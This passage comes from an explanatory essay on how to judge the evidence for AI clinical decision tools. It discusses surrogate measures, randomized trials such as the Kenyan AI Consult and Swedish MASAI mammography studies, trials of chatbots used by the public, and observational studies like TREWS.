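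The gap between the two measures is unsurprising. If over half of all visits involve a treatment error but only about 4% of patients fail to improve within eight days, most of those errors cannot have mattered much in the short run. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that effects on how patients feel, function or survive can generally be expected to be smaller, because many factors besides the treatment influence those outcomes.

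The ratings were also imperfect. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. That disagreement mostly adds noise and would not by itself make the AI group look better. A more serious problem is that AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the group without it. A physician who reads only the notes may rate the AI group's care higher even when clinicians without the tool provided the same care but did not write it down.

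Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the notes, and their ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors. The researchers suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to improve their scores on it. Clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model's criteria, so another OpenAI model might well rate the revised notes highly.

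### The randomized trial and its two answers

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested the tool in a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had the tool, and a third decided if they disagreed.

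As in the earlier study, the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had AI Consult. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Because treatment failure was rare, that odds ratio corresponds to roughly a 23% lower risk with the tool.

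The raw figures make AI Consult look slightly harmful, while the adjusted figures make it look helpful. The most likely explanation is that the two groups worked in a different mix of clinics. The researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and with only 103 clinicians, chance left the groups unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

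A simplified example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose there are two clinics, and treatment fails more often at the first because its patients are sicker. The tool reduces failures by a quarter at both:

| | First clinic | Second clinic | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12 of 300 fail (4%) | 7 of 700 fail (1%) | 19 of 1,000 fail (1.9%) |
| With AI | 18 of 600 fail (3%) | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 21 of 1,000 fail (2.1%) |

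The AI group has more failures overall only because more of its patients went to the first clinic. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion. The trial's adjustment also accounted for differences between clinicians, so that many failures among one clinician's patients would not count as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence against the tool. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, and it came from the trial's main analysis, not one added after a disappointing result.

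The adjusted result still neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out. The researchers estimated that the tool prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The results make an effect that large unlikely, but the trial was too small to confirm a reduction of a quarter. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

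The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Clinicians were free to ignore it. In a sample of 1,000 visits with red alerts, they followed the advice fully in only 20% and partly in 57%, although the physicians considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less to improve. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, also points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves.

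Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. A Penda clinician told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, his cold would probably have gone within two weeks, and the visit could easily have counted as a success on the trial's main measure.

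But the better notes may not have meant better care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics or adults with high blood pressure got a diagnosis. Some of these comparisons were small, but clinicians could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the notes could improve more than the treatment did.

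Prentice's condition fails in that case too. Suppose two patients' notes receive the same high rating, but only the first patient's clinician had the tool. If the tool improves notes more than care, the first patient has probably had worse care than the second, so the same rating indicates a different quality of care in each group.

A clinic could still sensibly use AI Consult based on this evidence. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. The trial found no sign of serious harm, although it was too small to rule out rare harms. However, the clinic could not honestly tell patients that the tool had been shown to improve their health.

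### Three ways of judging the same plans in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people who read notes reach the same verdict as people who see patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. An on-site physician next examined and treated the same patient independently, so neither plan affected the patient's care. The physician later graded the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

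The health workers took the advice seriously. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care.

The on-site physicians saw little difference. In the 450 cases where the grading was properly blinded, they found errors in 64% of the original plans. The error rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with the advice, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2. Slightly fewer plans left out a necessary drug, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

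Physicians from a local university and teaching hospital, who read the records afterwards, rated the advice more favorably. They reviewed 59 cases, which the researchers had selected because the on-site physicians had judged the original plan especially harmful or had seen a large change after the advice. The academic physicians found that the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of only 4 points, from 93%. With so few patients, the uncertainty ranges around the two estimates overlap, so part of the gap may be chance. But the academic physicians also judged the revised plans less harmful on several measures, while the on-site physicians did not clearly prefer the revised plans on any.

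Much of the disagreement seems to come from cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model led health workers to do more about the condition, and the academic physicians gave them more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work for them or thought it had little to do with the reason for their visit. Nobody followed the patients long enough to learn which group was right.

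Laboratory tests provided a third check that depends less on opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that would have done so. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. The 27 extra anaemia tests would have found one case (about 4%), while 11% of comparison patients had abnormal results. This gives no sign that the model chose patients well, though one case in 27 is too few to prove that it chose them badly. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions barely changed.

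None of these measures is a final outcome, and the on-site physicians could have been wrong. But their judgments and the tests deserve more weight than the ratings of notes, because they can reveal facts that the health worker missed or didn't write down. The health workers' satisfaction deserves less weight. In the first Kenyan study, too, every clinician who answered the survey said that AI Consult improved their care.

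### Testing a process measure

Error counts and ratings of notes are process measures, which record what clinicians do rather than how patients fare. The best evidence for trusting such a measure would come from past trials that recorded both the measure and the final outcome. Researchers would plot one point for each trial, with the change in errors on one axis and the change in treatment failures on the other.

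Suppose that in each of ten trials of clinical advice, failures fell by close to 3% for every 10% cut in errors. A new system that cuts errors by 20% would then probably cut failures by about 6%. If instead the trials that cut errors by 20% had results ranging from 15% fewer failures to 10% more, the new system's error count would be a very poor guide to its effect on patients. The comparison has to be between trials. It is not enough to show that patients with fewer errors in their notes do better, because clinicians may make fewer errors when the illness is simple.

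AI advice does not yet have a record like this. The Kenyan trial provides one data point, in which notes were clearly better but the effect on failures was very uncertain. In the British chest X-ray trial, faster reports did not lead to faster scans, which is another reason not to assume that early gains lead to later ones. A link found for one kind of system may also not hold for another, just as blood pressure is a poor surrogate when the drugs lower cholesterol. Ten trials of software that warns about drug interactions would be weak evidence about a chatbot that suggests diagnoses.

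A surrogate measure can even look better when care is worse. In the first Kenyan study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients given inappropriate medicines may have been content because they got what they wanted. An institution that judged a system by whether patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

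Trials of treatments can sometimes fill the gap. If AI advice leads clinicians to give more patients with high blood pressure a drug that trials have shown to prevent strokes, evaluators only need to check that the patients resemble those in the trials and that they keep taking the drug. Checking that they keep taking it takes months rather than decades, and would address one of the doubts that the on-site physicians in Nigeria may have had.

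### AI predictions as surrogates

Drug researchers have begun to use the output of AI systems as a surrogate measure. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA has accepted one such tool, AIM-MASH, for use in drug trials. It assesses tissue samples for a disease in which fat and inflammation damage the liver. Pathologists already make this assessment, so researchers can check the tool's readings against those of pathologists. If the tool is accurate, it is as good a surrogate as the pathologists' assessment, which is itself only a stand-in for outcomes such as liver failure.

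A more ambitious surrogate is a prediction of the final outcome itself. Dean and colleagues consider a model that estimates the risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a quick and cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers would train the model on untreated patients whose later health is known, then apply it to recordings made before and after a new treatment. If the recordings are two years apart, the model predicts seven years ahead from the first and five years ahead from the second, so that both predictions refer to the same date. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the treatment.

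This works only if the treatment's effect on heart failure shows up in the recording, and if the same recording implies the same risk in treated and untreated patients. That is essentially Prentice's condition again. Even a very accurate model can fail it, because its accuracy was established in patients who never had the treatment. A drug that made the recording look healthier but damaged the heart in a way the recording does not show would score well, much as encainide and flecainide would have. Researchers cannot test whether the condition holds without final outcomes from treated patients.

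Margueritte and colleagues try to make a surrogate more reliable by combining several measurements, choosing the combination whose response to treatment best matches that of the final outcome. They also show that no combination will be fully reliable if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that none of the measurements capture.

Dean and colleagues propose collecting the real outcome for a small number of treated patients and using it to correct the model. Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 12% both for 10,000 treated patients and for a random sample of 1,000 of them, but 15% of the sample develop heart failure. The researchers would then raise their estimate for the whole group by three percentage points. This is practical when the outcome is expensive but quick to measure, such as a finding on a heart scan, because researchers can pay for enough scans straight away. When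 the outcome is death within five years, they still have to wait five years for the sample's results.

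## Randomized trials of AI advice

A trial that randomly assigns AI advice can measure the final outcome directly instead of inferring it from a surrogate. However, many trials don't measure the final outcome, and when researchers do wait for it, the software they tested has often been replaced by the time they report their results. A trial's findings also depend on what the researchers randomized and what they compared the AI with.

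### Randomizing patients, clinicians or cases

The simplest design randomizes patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman et al., 2026) describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For some, software raised an early warning and automatically notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

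When a trial randomizes individual patients, the same doctors treat both groups. A doctor who has often received the software's reminders about sepsis may start looking for it in every patient, and the trial will then understate the benefit. Researchers can avoid this by randomizing clinicians or whole clinics, but they then need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to fare alike. If each clinician treats *m* patients and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, a trial that randomizes clinicians needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomizes patients individually. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.02, it needs nearly three times as many. The groups can also end up uneven when there are few clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

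When decisions are brief and separate, such as reading a scan or ruling on bail, researchers can randomize cases so that the same person decides some with AI advice and some without. This largely removes the effect of differences in skill between people, but what a person learns from the AI can affect every later case, including those decided without advice.

### Choosing the comparator

Most trials compare AI with current practice, which is what a hospital would be replacing. Some use a weaker comparison, such as a waiting list, and a chatbot that does better than a waiting list may still be worse than a therapist. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomized trials, of which 30 compared the AI with standard care, 12 with a human-delivered alternative such as therapy by telephone, and 12 with a waiting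 list or nothing.

Comparing clinicians with and without AI isolates the effect of the advice, as long as nothing else differs between the groups. In the sepsis trial, the AI group also got the pharmacist's attention, so the result reflects the combined effect of both. Adding a third group in which the AI decides alone can show whether clinicians improve on the system's results or make them worse. Researchers can safely do this when the cases are written descriptions, but seldom when the decisions affect real patients.

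### How much worse is acceptable

A superiority trial tests whether outcomes are better with the AI, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether they are worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The non-inferiority design suits a system that saves work, because a hospital may accept equally good results for less effort.

The system passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within the margin. Suppose the margin is 20% more deaths. A trial that finds 5% more deaths, with an interval from 7% fewer to 19% more, passes. A smaller trial that finds 5% fewer deaths, with an interval from 25% fewer to 21% more, fails. A system can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the comparator, and fail even if it is as good or better.

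### The Swedish mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray), and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could take over part of the work. It randomized 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and analysed 105,915 of them.

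*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each examination to an AI group or a comparison group after the images had been taken. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or more. The radiologists saw the scores and made the final decision. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

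The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and in 20% to 30% of cases the earlier mammogram showed highly suspicious signs. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers.

The researchers published the quickest measures first. The 2023 report was a safety check on the first 80,000 women, and the trial could have been halted if the software had cut detection to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then described the cancers found in the whole trial. The main result came last, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström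 and colleagues, 2026).

| Published | Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Readings by radiologists, first 80,020 women | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| 2025 | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| 2026 | Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 2026 | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
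| 2026 | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There is strong evidence that AI reduced radiologists' work and increased detection. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and recalled almost exactly as many healthy women. Detection rose by 29%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%.

The result for interval cancers is less secure. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because the upper limit was below 1.20, but two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised that limit to about 1.21, according to the standard formula, which reproduces the published interval. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI reduces these cancers by 12%, but the trial did not establish any reduction.

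Choosing the margin is a value judgment. Twenty per cent of 1.76 per 1,000 is about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and at that speed the AI method saves about 1,800 hours per 100,000 women. Whether 35 later diagnoses would be acceptable in exchange for those hours depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time. The trial's best estimate is no increase in interval cancers, but its data do not exclude the figure of 28 extra cases per 100,000 in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

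### What the extra cancers mean

The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret, although it looks like the clearest benefit to women. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found either at screening or in the interval afterwards. It was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Two randomized groups of almost equal size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, yet 65 more cancers were found in the AI group. Screening found 76 more, and only 11 fewer appeared later.

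Some of the extra cancers were probably found years before they would have caused symptoms, which is the purpose of screening, but others might never have caused any. Finding those harmless cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment that cannot help them. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Even if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

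The figures for in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, show how uninformative the measure can be. Screening found 68 of them with AI and 45 without. Yet Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sensitivity for in situ cancers was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without.

Some evidence suggests that overdiagnosis does not explain most of the increase. The AI group did not have more in situ cancers of the lowest grade, which are the most likely to be harmless, and about half of the additional in situ cancers were of the highest grade. The additional invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection and overdiagnosis both produce small tumours that have not spread, so the expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is too quick to take this as a sign of real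 benefit. Experience with an older generation of detection software is also a reason for caution. In a study cited by Lång and colleagues, it increased the detection of in situ cancers by about a third without finding more invasive ones, and its use could not ultimately be justified.

Later screening rounds could help settle the matter. If the extra cancers were simply found early, fewer should turn up in the AI group later and the two groups' totals should converge, whereas the gap should persist if those cancers were harmless. This works only while the comparison group is screened without AI, since AI would find harmless cancers there too. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already started using the method.

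Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the three reports included breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an outcome. The trial also tested one AI system on one make of machine, with mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. A similar screening programme that is short of radiologists has good grounds for adopting the method to save work, but not yet for telling women that it saves lives.

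### Accurate systems and the people who use them

In MASAI, specialists used the software for a familiar task. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are in a very different position. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial in which 1,298 people in the UK were given written medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

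When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

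In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important facts. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users then chose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were correct, and did hardly better than chance. So accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points before a model named a relevant condition and by another 34 afterwards. Some of the errors came from the models. Two users described a type of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

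Tests without real users would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on examination questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to real users' results.

The participants were not ill, and people describing their own pain might leave out more or fewer details. The three models are also well behind current ones, which may be better at asking for missing facts. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots. The finding that tests without users failed to predict results with users is more likely to hold for newer models. Researchers could repeat the trial fairly quickly to check whether a newer model has solved the problem.

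Doctors using an earlier model had also scored lower than the model working alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

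This result is thin evidence that the doctors should have left the cases to GPT-4, though many people took it that way. The score for GPT-4 alone came from three runs through the six cases, and its advantage over doctors working without it could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the model, while the doctors got no help with theirs. And the cases were vignettes, with the facts already gathered.

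The task matters too. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients instead of diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), but the doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

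### A judge with and without a risk score

In court, detention hides some of the outcomes that a randomized trial would need. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues have analysed a trial that faced this problem. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) says the trial randomized which cases had an algorithm's assessment shown to the judge before the decision on pretrial release.

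The missing outcomes largely cancel out between the two sets of cases, as in the earlier bail example. Imai's analysis divides defendants into groups, called principal strata, by what each would do under either decision. For example, some would commit a crime only if released, and others would commit none either way. Nobody knows which stratum a given defendant belongs to, but with some assumptions researchers can estimate how the advice changed the judge's decisions within each one.

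This matters because the total number of detentions can hide the effect. If the advice led the judge to detain ten more people who would have offended and ten fewer who would not, the total would stay the same although every change was an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and their analysis suggests that the algorithm alone would have done worse. In the studies that Meehl and his successors collected, formulas usually did at least as well as experts. This result is a useful counterexample, but it concerns only one judge and one algorithm.

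### Getting used to the advice

A judge who sees risk scores in half of her cases may start to follow the algorithm's approach in the other half. Imai and colleagues looked for this effect and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi examined, 149 of them in medicine, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

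They propose measuring four effects separately. Invented figures for a clinician's accuracy a year into a trial show how these differ:

| The clinician's situation | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had the AI | 80 |
| Has it today for the first time | 86 |
| Has had it all year and has it today | 83 |
| Has had it all year but not today | 76 |

The immediate effect is the gain from first getting the AI, here 6 decisions. The habituation effect is the change that comes with long use, here a loss of 3, perhaps because the clinician has stopped checking the advice or has begun to ignore it. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 3, which is what a hospital that adopts the system permanently will get. The skilling effect is the difference between a clinician who has lost the AI and one who never had it, here a loss of 4.

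A trial that randomizes cases can badly misestimate the global effect. Suppose a clinician has the AI for a random half of her cases, and this changes her performance half as much as having it for all of them would. She will be right in 84.5 of 100 cases with the AI and 78 of 100 without it. The trial will show a gain of 6.5 percentage points, more than twice the global effect, partly because using the AI has made her less accurate without it.

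Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomize clinicians to different schedules. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This separates all four effects, but it divides the clinicians among more groups, so each estimate is less precise.

There is some evidence that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. The MASAI results are somewhat reassuring. Radiologists in that trial rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they worked both with and without the AI. Without it, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme had found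 before the trial.

### Counting positive trials

Of the 54 trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 40 were positive, 9 were neutral, 4 were mixed and 1 was negative. The number of trials depends heavily on what a review includes. An earlier review they cite had found 86 trials by 2023, and Wang and Baiocchi covered 149 medical trials.

Forty positive trials out of 54 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Ceccarelli and colleagues judged each trial by its own main outcome and took its authors' interpretation into account. They classed diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome, alongside symptoms and deaths, so a trial could count as positive without improving anyone's health. Follow-up ranged from two weeks to a year. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting, so none of the 40 positive results had been repeated.

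Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 trials of AI for heart disease in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit, mostly on intermediate measures. In one, doctors assessed heart scans 27% faster, and in another, a device helped staff capture an ultrasound view 28 seconds sooner. Only seven trials had a low risk of bias. The largest, which introduced AI stethoscopes in British practices serving about 1.55 million patients, did not clearly change how many people were newly diagnosed with heart failure.

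Ong and colleagues found one encouraging result for patients. When they pooled trials of AI that reads heart images or recordings to support clinicians' decisions, major events such as heart attacks were 26% less common with the AI, with an interval from 4% to 42%. They rated the certainty of their pooled results as low or very low, so this finding justifies a larger trial more than it justifies relying on such systems.

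None of these reviews gives a simple count of trials that measured final outcomes, but the number is clearly small. Taj and colleagues found nine studies of AI advice in general hospital medicine and similar settings, six of them randomized. Four of the nine reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomized. Only one randomized trial had deaths as its main outcome, and its benefit was concentrated in patients the algorithm had classed as high risk.

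### When the model has been replaced

MASAI, which tested version 1.7 of Transpara, enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share changed little, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

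A hospital using version 2.1 can therefore expect more of the visible cancers to get a second reader, but it has little reason to expect fewer interval cancers than MASAI found. Lång and colleagues stored the trial's images so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the women's outcomes. If a new version sends nearly all the same examinations to a second reader, most of the trial's result should apply to it.

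Testing a new version of the software on stored images cannot show how radiologists will respond to it. They may look less carefully at an image scored 9 instead of 10, or stop looking for what the software misses once they learn that it is rarely wrong. Hospitals should therefore test a sample of radiologists working with the new version. They should also check its scores on their own patients, since the same threshold may flag a different share of them. Repeating the whole trial makes sense if the new version changes who reads the images, for instance by clearing low-risk women without a radiologist.

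Less carries over for chatbots, because researchers cannot replay an old conversation with a new model when the user would have answered the new model's questions differently. But a trial like Bean's doesn't have to wait for a slow outcome, so developers could run one for each major version. The long trials could then focus on whether better decisions lead to better health, a link that probably changes less between versions.

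None of this is possible unless researchers record exactly what they tested. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of medicine's standard checklist for reporting trials, added 14 items, such as the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. Ong and colleagues found that the heart trials followed it only moderately well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further, with 33 guidelines for trials of people using AI. It recommends keeping the same model version throughout the trial and watching for people in the comparison group who use AI on their own. It also advises readers to treat a single trial as evidence about the configuration tested, not about AI in general.

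One of its proposals would lengthen the delay. A new causal claim would be accepted only if chance alone would produce such a large difference in fewer than one in 200 trials, instead of the usual one in 20. MASAI's rise in detection would meet that standard, but its rise in sensitivity would not. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about 70% more participants. That may be worthwhile for a claim that will guide policy for decades, but not for software that will be obsolete before the extra participants have been followed up.

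Developers may prefer to show only that each new version is not much worse than the last, which is quick, but the losses can add up. If each version is allowed to cause up to 20% more interval cancers than the one before, three updates could cause up to 73% more without any of them failing its test. Comparing each version with the original standard of two radiologists without AI would prevent this, as long as some hospitals still work that way.

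## Observation of AI systems in use

Once most hospitals have adopted an AI system, researchers have few left to randomize. They can still study the records that hospitals keep on every patient, which cover more people over longer periods than almost any trial. The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened to the same patients without the system.

### Comparing periods and hospitals

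The simplest method compares a hospital's results before and after it switches the system on. This method attributes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime to the system. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found seven non-randomized studies and judged six of them to be at critical risk of bias, the worst rating. One compared about 16 months of ordinary care with about one month of AI-assisted care, so any difference might be due only to the time of year.

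Comparing hospitals over the same months removes the seasons but brings in the differences between hospitals. Researchers can combine the two methods, as these invented death rates for sepsis show:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that installs the system | 16% | 13% | −3 points |
| Hospital that does not | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

Comparing deaths before and after the system was introduced suggests that it reduced them by 3 points, and comparing the two hospitals afterwards suggests a reduction of 5 points. But deaths also fell by 2 points at the hospital without the system, so the best estimate of the reduction is 1 point. That estimate is right only if deaths would otherwise have fallen by the same amount at both hospitals.

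Introducing an AI system at different sites at different times makes it easier to check whether the system caused a change in outcomes. If ten hospitals start using it in different months and deaths fall at each one just after it starts, any other explanation has to account for the timing of all ten declines. If managers choose the order at random, the rollout is a randomized trial. If the most enthusiastic hospitals go first, their enthusiasm may explain some of the early gains.

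An alert can also change which patients researchers count. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 cases of sepsis a year and 150 of these patients die. An alert then leads them to diagnose 200 more cases, all so mild that the patients would have recovered anyway. The alert has saved no lives, but the death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 15% to 12.5%, a relative drop of 17%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, with a confidence interval of 9% to 29%. Extra mild cases could account for part of that reduction in any study that counted only diagnosed patients. Counting deaths among everyone admitted avoids the problem but makes a real effect harder to detect.

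### The TREWS study

Suchi Saria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built one of the most closely studied sepsis alerts, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals. When it raised an alert, clinicians could open a page in the patient's record and enter whether they thought the patient had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts this way, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

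The study of deaths appeared in 2022. TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to Taj and colleagues, the analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with the rest. Patients with a confirmed alert in that time were about 18% less likely to die in hospital, and they also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

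Because everyone in this comparison had TREWS, the study estimated the benefit of responding quickly to the alert, not the benefit of installing the system. Later accounts do not make this distinction clear. Cleveland Clinic (2025), an investor in Bayesian Health, which sells the system, wrote that the system's performance and high adoption "led to an 18% relative reduction in mortality". *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the study a trial, although it involved no random assignment.

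Several things other than speed could explain the result. Differences in how sick the patients were could bias it in either direction. Doctors hurry to patients who look terrible, which would put more deaths in the quick group and hide some of the benefit of speed. Patients who are hard to diagnose would make that benefit look larger. For example, an elderly man who is confused but has no fever may wait longer for a diagnosis and also be more likely to die. Staffing could matter too, because a ward with enough nurses will probably answer alerts sooner and give better care for the rest of the stay.

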